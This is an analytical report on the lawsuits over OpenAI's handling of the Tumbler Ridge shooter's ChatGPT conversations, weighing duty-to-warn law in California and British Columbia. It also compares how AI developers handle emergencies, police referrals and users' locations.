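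OpenAI argues that the lawsuits belong in Canada because the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, and a Californian court cannot compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also says the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. It argues that the province's interest in those questions "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state" (quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

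A court would need witnesses from British Columbia to decide whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But the evidence about who read the conversations, what they recommended and why OpenAI stayed silent is mostly in San Francisco. The plaintiffs need that evidence first, because without it they can't show that OpenAI did anything wrong.

The Province's own lawsuit weakens OpenAI's public-interest argument, because it is hard to argue that California should give way out of respect for British Columbia when British Columbia's government has chosen to sue in California. But the Province is a litigant seeking the best result, so its choice is not a neutral opinion about where justice is best done. It also had a practical reason to want access to American procedures for obtaining documents. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports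 that Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the government that history.

OpenAI, a Californian company, wants Canadian judges to apply Canadian law, while Canadian families plead Californian law. This is unusual, since companies usually prefer their home court and home law. The difference in damages is a likely reason, though OpenAI has not given it. British Columbia does not compensate parents for grief when a child dies, and because a young child rarely supports anyone financially, the award can be very small. California lets parents recover for the loss of a child's companionship. Canada also limits damages for pain and suffering, which would matter to a survivor with injuries as severe as Maya Gebala's.

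If the judge keeps the cases, she will still have to use California's three-step method to choose between Californian and Canadian law. If she dismisses them, she will probably require OpenAI to accept the jurisdiction of the Canadian courts. As of 8 December 2026, there was no reported ruling on where the cases should be heard.

### The order on the chat logs and the argument about duty

On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected all three reasons OpenAI and Altman gave for sealing the passages in the court papers that quoted the shooter's conversations. They had cited the continuing RCMP investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications.

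Neither the RCMP nor any public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy, and the Province opposed it. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This could matter beyond sealing, because an AI company might otherwise cite the act as a reason not to volunteer information to the police.

The judge allowed narrow redactions of instructions for making weapons and the names of living third parties. She ordered the plaintiffs to file the other material publicly on 8 December. The complete chat logs, which the Province attached to its complaint, stay under seal while the two sides negotiate over them.

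She also wrote in the order that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", according to the Canadian Press. That description is closer to the product claims than to the duty to warn, but the order was about redactions and did not decide whether any claim is valid.

By then, OpenAI had filed a second motion, arguing that it had no legal duty to tell the police about the shooter. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that the company filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December. OpenAI denies in the motion that it has the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an easily identifiable person. Judge Corley had not ruled on this motion either by 8 December.

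OpenAI has made a similar argument in a lawsuit about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Claiming ignorance is harder in the Tumbler Ridge case because OpenAI's own staff had discussed calling the police.

### Is an AI company like a therapist?

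The plaintiffs' analogy between OpenAI and a therapist is weakest on the relationship with the person who poses the danger. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, examines him and can sometimes have him confined. OpenAI sold or gave Van Rootselaar access to a general-purpose program. Two precedents help the company. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can argue that it has no therapist's duties either, since the pastors had none even though they met the man in person. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court applying Californian law held that a website's operator was not responsible for the death of a user who bought drugs through a contact he made there.

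The plaintiffs can answer that the website in *Dyroff* merely put people in touch with each other, whereas ChatGPT writes its own replies. Unlike a therapist, OpenAI also has a record of every word, can change how the model answers and can end the service at once. Lior thinks the *Tarasoff* duty is adaptable enough to cover new relationships such as this one. That is possible, but a federal judge who has to predict what the state's highest court would do may be reluctant to extend the duty that far.

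The plaintiffs cannot establish a duty to warn just by showing that the shooting was foreseeable. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the Supreme Court of California held that considerations such as foreseeability can limit a duty to protect but cannot create one. The duty requires a special relationship or some other basis, unless the defendant helped to create the danger. The allegations about ChatGPT's replies may therefore turn out to be more useful to the families than the allegations about the failure to warn.

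OpenAI also has a fairly strong argument that the victims were not identifiable. Poddar's doctors knew which woman he meant. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege a threat to "real people", but the public accounts do not indicate that Van Rootselaar had named a person or a school by June 2025. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood if he was released. The county released him without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The Supreme Court of California found no duty to warn, because he had threatened a large group rather than a particular child. Washington's approach in *Volk* would be more favourable to the families.

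The court in *Thompson* adopted its rule partly because a warning to a whole neighbourhood would achieve little. But if OpenAI had called the police, they could have visited Van Rootselaar and checked whether she had access to guns without knowing whom she might shoot. The lack of a named victim is therefore a good reason not to require OpenAI to warn victims, but a weaker reason not to require it to contact the police.

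Message C is closer to *Tarasoff*. As far as anyone knows, the traveller has only one former partner in Berlin, and she says she will kill him tonight. The company doesn't have his name, but the *Tarasoff* court said that a therapist doesn't always need to be told the name if "a moment's reflection" would reveal who was in danger. The police could probably find him within an hour.

Predicting violence is difficult for therapists and could be much harder for an AI company because it has so many users. Suppose a service has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning a killing, and its software catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one harmless user in 10,000. The software would flag about 100,000 harmless people, more than 1,000 for each would-be killer it caught. A duty to report everyone it flags would overwhelm the police with false alarms.

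This is a good argument against a broad duty, but it has less force in the Tumbler Ridge cases. If the plaintiffs are right, people had already reviewed the account and found the threat credible, so the software's error rate is irrelevant. *Tarasoff* also required therapists only to use the judgement their profession expects, not to predict violence perfectly. AI companies have no equivalent professional standard yet. A court might have to construct one from the companies' own policies, and it might then hold a company with a cautious policy to a stricter standard than a careless competitor.

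Even if the prediction was correct, the families must show that telling the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. *Tarasoff* is a discouraging example for them, because the police were told about Poddar and let him go.

The analogy with therapists may favour the plaintiffs on confidentiality. Therapists must break a professional confidence to give a warning. Lior argues that AI companies have weaker duties of secrecy, so the law can more easily require them to warn. This seems right as legal doctrine. But people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a therapist precisely because nobody appears to be listening, and they may stop if they expect the company to tell the police.

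There is some evidence of this effect among therapists' patients. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states before and after they adopted *Tarasoff* rules and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggests that patients hide violent thoughts, or that therapists avoid dangerous patients. One study of this kind can't rule out other differences between the states, and a chatbot's most dangerous users might switch to a rival app rather than stay silent. OpenAI reports that after repeated safe responses, Van Rootselaar wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

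Negligent undertaking does not obviously fill the gaps. OpenAI ran a safety team that looked for violent users, and the plaintiffs could say it had taken on protecting people from them. They would still need to meet one of the three further conditions. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew about the team, so nobody relied on it, and OpenAI had not taken over the duties of the police. It is also hard to argue that banning the account made the town less safe than doing nothing would have. Reliance could be easier to prove in future because OpenAI said publicly, after the April lawsuits, that it notifies the police about imminent and credible threats.

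### The same facts under British Columbian law

*Tarasoff* doesn't bind Canadian courts, so OpenAI's argument that it is not a therapist would matter less in British Columbia. A judge there would ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable and whether the relationship between OpenAI and the victims was close enough to justify a duty (the "proximity" requirement). If so, the judge would consider whether wider concerns, such as privacy or unlimited liability, were a reason not to impose the duty.

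A duty of care is harder to establish when the complaint is about a failure to act. The leading case is *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), in which a guest drove home drunk from a private party and injured a teenager in another car. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty. It described three situations in which a duty to act can arise: when the defendant draws people into a risk that it created or controls, when it supervises someone vulnerable, such as a child, and when it performs a public function or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public.

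Bars belong to the last group. Canadian law requires them to take reasonable care to protect other road users from drunk customers. The court in *Childs* distinguished them from private hosts because bars can monitor how much people drink and profit when they drink more. The plaintiffs could argue much the same about an AI company, which can monitor conversations and often earns money from heavy users. Bars seem a better comparison than therapists, because ChatGPT wasn't treating the shooter.

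OpenAI would reply that everyone knows a drunk driver is dangerous, while most people who write about violence never hurt anybody. Governments have also regulated bars closely for generations, but Canada's rules for chatbot companies are still in a bill. OpenAI might add that banning her account was equivalent to refusing to serve her. The plaintiffs would then ask why she could so easily come back under a second account.

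A British Columbian case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), may help the families argue that the victims were identifiable. A psychiatrist examined a man accused of attacking a sex worker in Vancouver and learned that he planned to kill others. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this, although lawyer-client privilege protected the examination. The court said the danger could be to an identifiable group, provided the threatened harm was serious and imminent. The sex workers of one district were such a group, and the pupils of one small-town school surely would be too.

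But *Smith v. Jones* decided only when a professional may speak, not when one must. Its requirement that the danger be imminent is also a difficulty for plaintiffs who complain that OpenAI stayed silent eight months before the attack. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a commentary by kylaleelawyer, describes the Province's legal theory as new and the obstacles as real. Both points apply in either country.

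Another advantage for OpenAI in Canada is that it could try to bring the police, the school or the health services into the case if it thinks they share the blame. It probably couldn't do that in San Francisco. Its repeated references to those institutions suggest that it plans to try. The families might have a slightly better chance of establishing a duty in British Columbia than in California, but they would probably receive less money if they won.

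### The risk of rewarding companies that look away

OpenAI would be in a stronger legal position if it had never examined Van Rootselaar's conversations, because there would have been no flag, no staff discussion and no alleged recommendation for it to ignore. A rule that imposes a duty only on companies that know about a danger gives companies a reason not to look for one, the perverse incentive Lior warns about.

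In another case, Edelson PC represents a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner harass her. According to the complaint, OpenAI's safety system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons", and a human reviewer then restored his account. A company without a safety system would not have created this kind of evidence for her lawyers to use.

This problem has come up before in American internet law. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message on one of its boards because it screened what users posted. A competitor that did not screen posts had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that moderate content in good faith, under a heading that refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening.

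Courts could reduce the incentive without new legislation by judging a company on what it *should* have known. *Tarasoff* already applies this standard to therapists, who can be liable for missing what a competent colleague would have seen. But the standard also pushes companies to examine more private conversations, which the EU's ban on general monitoring obligations is meant to prevent.

The incentive to avoid looking for threats may also be weaker than it appears, because AI companies monitor users for other reasons, including fraud, hacking and the bad publicity that follows a shooting. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about but doesn't require them to search for it. Many large companies search voluntarily, even though this rule gives them a reason not to, and together they send millions of reports a year. Unlike an AI company assessing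 threats, though, they have software that can match known illegal images with few mistakes, and federal law protects them from most lawsuits over their reports.

A narrow duty based on that model could require a company to contact the police once a trained employee had concluded that a threat was credible, and protect the company from lawsuits if it reported in good faith or reasonably decided not to. If the plaintiffs' account is true, OpenAI would have breached such a duty in June 2025. A company would not be in breach if its software had flagged a message but nobody had read it yet. Because companies could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, lawmakers would also have to require a minimum level of review.

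## What AI developers' emergency policies say and how they work across countries

AI developers have one set of emergency rules for how the model answers a user when someone is in danger, and another for what staff do afterwards, such as reading a flagged conversation or calling the police. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules for the model in some detail and apply them worldwide. They publish much less about the rules for staff, including how they decide which country's police to contact.

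### What the model should tell the user

OpenAI's instructions for its models, the Model Spec, grade each rule by who can override it. In the 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the rule "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" is at the highest level, so neither a deployer nor a user can switch it off. Under this rule, an assistant that identifies a dangerous situation should raise it without being asked, but without being judgmental or too prescriptive.

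One of OpenAI's examples is a user who smells gas in the kitchen. In the approved answer, the assistant suggests that the user "might consider leaving the area" and then contact the local emergency services or the gas company. Detailed instructions, such as turning off the main valve in the basement, break the rule because mistaken advice could get someone hurt. That reason is sound, but the approved wording is too tentative. Someone who can smell a lot of gas should leave, and the assistant needs to tell the traveller in message A to phone 112 now.

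She also asked whether she *has* to do anything, which is a legal question. By default, the assistant should give legal information without definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer or suggest a professional. If it followed that default too literally, it would send her to a lawyer. It would do better to tell her to call emergency services and add one sentence explaining that French law generally requires people to help.

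In another example, a stranger loiters outside a frightened user's home at night. The assistant should tell the user to call the emergency services. It should not say that it is contacting the police itself, a reply OpenAI labels "Overstepping". That reply would also be false from an assistant that can only write text, but the label suggests that OpenAI objects to the assistant taking the decision away from the user.

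The example closest to message C is a user who writes "I want to shoot someone." The approved reply suggests talking to someone the user trusts or seeking professional support. It doesn't mention that an employee might read the conversation and call the police. A warning might make some users reconsider, but others would switch to another app.

For suicide, a rule at the highest level requires the assistant to advise anyone in imminent danger to seek help immediately. The sample replies give the American 988 number and tell people in other countries to check with their local health services. Under a separate passage, which deployers and users can override, the assistant should offer crisis resources "ideally tailored to the user's location", so it isn't strictly required to give a number that works where the user is. OpenAI later added rules for under-18s, including that the assistant should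 urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, lists protections for users that a deployer can't remove. One is that Claude should always refer users to "relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when there is a risk to human life, even if it can't go into more detail.

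If the travel app ran on Claude and the Dublin firm had told it to discuss only bookings, Claude would normally obey. Under the constitution, Claude should assume that such an instruction has a business reason, as it should when an airline's assistant is told not to discuss the weather. But in message A, Claude would still have to tell the traveller to phone for help, or at least give her basic safety information, before it went back to hotels. The rule applies to a risk to anyone's life, not just the user's, so it also covers message B and is broader than the crisis duties in the American laws and the Canadian bill.

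Anthropic's constitution leaves Claude to work out which emergency services are relevant. Anthropic also accepts that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, so the document is evidence only of how the company wants Claude to behave.

### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

OpenAI publicly explained its referral policy after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned its executives to Ottawa. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to him in a letter dated 26 February 2026 that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral when it banned the shooter's account in June 2025.

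OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible. A user may be planning an attack without telling ChatGPT the target, the means or the timing, so reviewers can now refer an account when those details are missing. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the shooter's account if it discovered the same conversations today.

OpenAI has changed the evidence it needs, but the new protocol still requires a credible and imminent risk. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the promise about the shooter's account, because the attack came eight months after the ban. If that account now qualifies, "imminent" must include a danger with no known date, and the letter doesn't define the limits of the term. Message C would qualify more easily, since the traveller names a target and says she will act tonight.

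In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked, and to direct users to local helplines "when a user's location is known". Finding the right police force during an emergency may take up the time a company needs to prevent a death. A direct contact could save hours, but one in Canada wouldn't help the man in Berlin.

Canada got these promises by applying pressure. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, the justice minister had threatened legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, and the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their procedures. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, reported that by 10 April Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report on them. Canadian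 officials can therefore examine rules that most governments have never seen.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes the process. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context and pass a small number of cases on for deeper investigation. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. The policy does not specify whether that means the police where the user is, where the victim is, or both.

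The words "to others" matter because they leave out self-harm. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI's policy in 2025 was not to automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Message B fits neither category, because the traveller isn't threatening anyone and the person at risk isn't the user. The policy apparently leaves her to get help for her brother herself, which is reasonable as long as ChatGPT gives her a number that works.

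#### What the referral figures show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, a little over two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is rising.

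The service has hundreds of millions of users, so the figure works out at roughly one referral per million users or fewer. Human reviewers therefore probably discard the great majority of the conversations that the software flags. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records only 28 emergency requests for user data from governments between January and June 2026. The two figures cover different periods, but OpenAI seems to volunteer information in emergencies much more often than governments request it.

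OpenAI did not break down the referrals by place or outcome, so it is unclear how many went to police outside the United States. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 covering the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised to include anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful data would be a table of referrals by country, with the number that led to a welfare check or an arrest.

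OpenAI announced the figure along with a plan to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such chats, it may temporarily pause the account. But in the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant never to "change or quit the conversation" when discussing mental health. The two instructions will conflict when a user is both violent and suicidal, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter turned out to be. An assistant can't give anyone an emergency number once it has closed the chat, so its last message should include one.

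### Trusted contacts

For suicidal adults, OpenAI's main alternative to the police is a friend or relative. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user can name one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If software detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation. If the reviewer agrees, the contact receives a short message, without a chat transcript, that says suicide came up in a worrying way and suggests checking in.

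This is less intrusive than a call to the police, and the user has agreed to it in advance. But few people plan for a crisis, so many who need a contact won't have named one. The feature is also unavailable on work and university accounts.

It works less well across borders. Suppose the traveller had written in Marseille that she wanted to die, and her trusted contact was her sister in Ontario. OpenAI's sample message advises a contact who is worried about immediate safety to call "your local emergency services". For the sister that means 911, whose call-takers would then have to find a way to reach French emergency services. The sample also doesn't include the user's location, so if the sister doesn't know about the holiday, she may send the police to an empty flat. OpenAI could fix much of this by letting users choose in advance to share their country, or by adding a line on what to do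 if the person is abroad.

Local law affects the feature's legal terms more than its design. Users in Lyon and Los Angeles get essentially the same feature, with the same triggers. It is available in most countries, and users and contacts must be at least 18, or 19 in Korea. Depending on the country, either OpenAI's American company or its Irish subsidiary is responsible for the contact's personal data. Where the law requires a legal basis for using the data, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests", and in exceptional cases on the "vital interests" of someone whose life is in danger. Both terms come from European privacy law.

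OpenAI lets parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers detect acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also told them when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

### Anthropic's referrals, and the rules at Google and Meta

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported two users to the police in the late summer and autumn of 2026. In the first case, which the San Francisco Standard reported from police records, a user told Claude one Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the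 process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

In the second case, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the local broadcaster WINK News, reports that Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police, who arrested her. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony in Florida. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary.

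In both cases the user and the target were in the United States. In the San Francisco case they were apparently in the same city as Anthropic, which had good reason to take the threat seriously but took more than three days to report it. The weekend may have delayed the report, or the reviewers may have needed time to decide. At that speed, a warning about message C would reach the German police long after the man in Berlin had died.

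Anthropic's usage policy bans threats and incitement to violence in every country, and its privacy policy lets it give user data to the authorities to prevent harm. Brinsa complains that the published policies set out what Anthropic *may* do, but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. This criticism seems fair. A detailed threshold could help dangerous users avoid detection, but Anthropic could publish one as general as OpenAI's "imminent and credible" without that risk.

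Google's and Meta's rules are older and cover all their services, not just chatbots. Google's policy on government requests allows it to give data to an agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention, so Google, unlike OpenAI, doesn't distinguish between self-harm and harm to others. But the policy is mainly about responding to authorities' requests, and doesn't commit Google to contacting them on its own initiative. Meta's Community Standards, which also cover AI-generated content, say that Meta works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm.

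Local law can change where a company applies its emergency policy. In 2017 Facebook, now Meta, began using software to find posts by suicidal users so that its staff could contact the emergency services if necessary. It introduced the system in the United States and many other countries but left out the European Union because of the bloc's privacy rules, even though several EU countries punish people who ignore someone in danger.

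### Working out where the user is

O'Leary's promise of local helplines depends on knowing the user's location. An assistant has several clues, and all of them can be wrong.

| Clue | What it suggests about the traveller | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account country | Canada | It shows where she signed up or pays, not where she is |
| Network address | France on hotel wi-fi, but perhaps Canada on her phone | Roaming phones and private networks can route traffic through another country |
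| The phone's own location | Marseille | The app needs her permission |
| Language | Very little, if she writes in English | People in dozens of countries write in English |
| What she types | Nothing in message A, Montreal in B, Berlin in C | The place may be where someone else is |

The IP address is the most common clue to a user's location because every internet connection has one. But a roaming phone often sends its data through its home network, so a traveller in France could have a Toronto IP address.

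The arrangement between the two companies can also hide her location. If the Dublin firm's server forwards her message to the model, the San Francisco developer may see only that server's address. The model would then have no indication that she is in France unless she mentioned it or the Dublin firm passed on her location. Deployers could easily fix this by including the user's country with each message, as long as they tell users and respect privacy law.

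An assistant can know the user's location and still give the wrong answer. In message B, an app that knows she is in Marseille might tell her to dial 112, which can't send an ambulance to Montreal. The assistant has to work out who needs help and where that person is. In message C, two places matter, because the traveller could use a crisis line that works in France, while the police are needed in both France and Germany.

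When the assistant isn't sure where the user is, it should give its best guess and name the country: "If you're in France, call 112." This adds a few words but lets the user correct a mistake without first having to answer questions. A wrong guess is more serious for suicide lines, which phones don't redirect, than for emergency numbers. Most mobile phones recognise both 112 and 911 as emergency numbers and connect the caller to the local service, so a traveller who dials the wrong one may still get through.

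A direct call also makes the user easier to locate than a company's referral does. Many smartphones automatically send their position to the call centre when someone dials an emergency number. A company that phones the police about a user may have only an IP address and a name.

### Tests of whether chatbots give the right number

In 2025 Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, who work in Poland, published *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* in *Scientific Reports*. They sent 29 chatbots increasingly alarming messages based on a standard questionnaire for assessing suicide risk, and graded the replies.

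None of the 29 chatbots met the original standard for an adequate response. Under a looser standard, 15 were marginal and 14 inadequate. Failing to give emergency contact details was one of the most common errors. Pichowicz said that most of the chatbots gave American numbers at first, and that only slightly more than half gave the right number even after learning where the user was.

The second result is more worrying because those chatbots had the location and still got the number wrong, so a misleading network address can't explain the error. However, the study covered many small mental health apps, and the models behind them are now old, so it is weak evidence of how the largest assistants would do today.

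According to Anthropic, software on its own Claude.ai service scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with crisis services, so users don't have to rely on the model for a number. The list comes from ThroughLine, which maintains verified helplines in more than 170 countries, such as 988 in Canada and the Samaritans in Britain. A checked list is much safer than a model's memory, since helplines close and change their numbers. But the banner appears on Claude.ai, so users of the Dublin firm's travel app would see one only if the firm built its own. A banner for suicide and self-harm also wouldn't help the man on the beach.

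Anthropic has tested how well its models handle these conversations. On single messages with a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer simulated conversations it scored 86%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. In a harder test, the models had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

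These are large improvements, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The drop between single messages and longer conversations matches OpenAI's admission in 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short chats. But the published scores combine several aspects of a good reply, so they don't show how often Claude gave a phone number that worked in the user's country. And because the tests covered suicide and self-harm, they don't show how Claude would handle a stranger's collapse.

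A better test would describe the same emergency to the assistant from several countries and include conflicting clues about location, such as a Canadian account, a French network address and a victim in Montreal. The tester would then check whether the emergency number the assistant gives connects from the user's phone, whether anyone answers, and whether that person can send help to the right place. A regulator could afford to run this test every month.

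### Assistants that can make the call themselves

An assistant that can only write text can reasonably be excused for not phoning an ambulance, but this excuse is weakening as newer products become able to act. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can write custom rules for what a dot may do and that a separate check runs before it acts.

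An agent like this might learn of an emergency before the user does. If the traveller had connected her messages, her dot could read her brother's message about the overdose while she slept. She wouldn't see the usual advice to call for help, so the dot would have to wake her, contact somebody in Montreal or do nothing. Doing nothing would be much harder to defend than a text-only assistant's silence.

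The 2025 Model Spec gives an agent reasons to hesitate before calling for help. It treats "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as overstepping, and it forbids sharing private information without explicit authorisation. These rules make sense when the user is awake and has a phone, but less sense if she is unconscious, or asleep while her brother is dying. OpenAI could ask new users whether their agent may call for help when someone's life is in danger and the user doesn't respond.

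Other machines already call for help automatically. Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to include eCall, which phones 112 after a serious crash and sends the car's location. Some smartwatches call emergency services if the wearer falls and stops moving, unless the wearer cancels during a countdown. An AI agent could use the same kind of countdown, but it would be interpreting words rather than measuring a physical event, and those words could come from a joke, a film script or a scam.

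Internet phone services often route emergency calls by the address registered to the number, and some block them. An agent running in an American data centre could therefore reach a call-taker in the wrong country, or nobody. When the emergency is where the user is, the safest design is probably for the agent to display the emergency number on the user's phone, ready to dial, so that the call goes to the local centre and includes the user's location. For an emergency elsewhere, the agent would need a directory of numbers that accept calls from abroad, and such directories have serious gaps even for human callers.

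Once an agent says it is calling, it must either get through or immediately tell the user it has failed, so that she can look for other help.

### Whose norms these policies follow

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly apply their own norms everywhere to what their assistants tell users. Their models are supposed to urge someone facing a danger to life to get help, whether the user is in France, where the law requires it, or in Ontario, where it usually doesn't. This is close to what most rescue laws require of a bystander, but the companies didn't derive it from those laws. The user's location changes which emergency number the assistant gives and, in principle, how it answers a legal question like the one in message A.

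Decisions about calling the police depend even more on the company's own norms. OpenAI's focus on credible threats to other people resembles the American rules for therapists, but no American statute required the company to adopt that threshold. Its reluctance to report suicidal users fits poorly with French law, under which ignoring a suicidal person can be a crime. The clearest commitments OpenAI has made to a particular country are to Canada. Governments can change these policies if they can threaten a large company with legislation and get its executives to meet with them.

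Most countries can't do that. A user in Senegal is subject to a referral threshold that OpenAI wrote in San Francisco and explained to Canadian ministers. It is unclear from the published policy whether the company would know whom to call in Senegal.

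## The user's location or the company's home as the source of the norm

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly apply their own norms everywhere, but it isn't obvious that they should. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) lists the places whose law an AI system might follow: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected by its actions are. The paper leaves open which of these should apply and whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. The choice matters for a company only where the law lets it choose, as it often does for the assistant's replies and voluntary referrals.

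In the 1990s, lawyers argued about a similar question for the internet. Some thought that online activity reached every country at once, so no single country could fairly regulate it. Goldsmith (1998) replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that people online are in one place and affect people in another, as they do when they use the telephone or the post. On this view, a country may regulate acts abroad that cause harm on its territory, and several countries may have a legitimate claim over the same act. That reply doesn't settle which country's norm a company should adopt when it is free to choose.

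Server location is the easiest candidate to rule out. Kerr's *Enforcing Law Online* (2007), a review of Goldsmith and Wu's book *Who Controls the Internet?*, describes an Australian libel case against Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. The company argued that Australian standards didn't bind it because its servers were in the United States. The High Court of Australia disagreed, holding that defamation occurs where someone downloads the article. Servers matter even less in an emergency, since a cloud company can move the traveller's messages between data centres without her noticing.

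### The user's location

The argument for following the norms of the place where the user is has three premises:

1. Emergency services are local, so useful advice depends on where the user is.
2. People plan around the law of the place where they are.
3. The people of a territory have the right to set its rules, including what strangers there owe each other.

Emergency services are local, so the man on the beach in message A needs a French ambulance, but in message B the ambulance has to come from Montreal. The user's location therefore matters only as a guess at where the victim is. Most people who report an emergency are probably in it or beside it, but there is no reason to guess when the user has named another city.

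The premise about planning is loosely true, since few tourists look up rescue law before a holiday but most expect local rules to apply to them. The harder problem is that the company may not know where the user is. When a French judge ordered Yahoo in 2000 to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, Yahoo said it couldn't tell which users were French. But it was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. Rough Type's *The old-world internet* quotes Goldsmith and Wu's account of the trial, which revealed that tracing services could identify a user's country with over 99% accuracy.

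Kerr notes that those geolocation services had gaps and that determined users could defeat them. Unlike someone shopping for Nazi memorabilia, someone whose brother is dying has no reason to hide their location, so accidental errors, such as those caused by a roaming phone, are the bigger worry. Even 99% accuracy would put a million of every 100 million users in the wrong country.

Under Goldsmith's test, whether it is fair to apply a distant country's law depends on what the company knew or should have known about where its acts would have effects, how serious the harm was, and how burdensome precautions would have been. In an emergency, the harm could be a death, and the precaution may be as simple as naming the country along with the phone number. Uncertainty about a user's location is therefore a reason to check it rather than ignore it.

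An assistant also has to use what it knows. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025 several AI systems gave only American rules when asked about buying pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that some countries sell freely and others restrict or ban. The paper proposes a way to measure such failures. For a query *q* and a place *g*, *L* is the distribution of locally appropriate answers and *S* is the distribution of the system's answers. A system is "geo-aligned" if the difference between *L* and *S* stays below a set tolerance for every query and place.

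In the paper's invented example, the right mix of answers for the United States is 80% "with an ID", 15% "requires prescription" and 5% a warning about doping rules in sport. A system that answers "with an ID" 99.8% of the time has a divergence of 0.771. One that splits its answers 70%, 20% and 10% among the three has a divergence of 0.029, so it is much better aligned.

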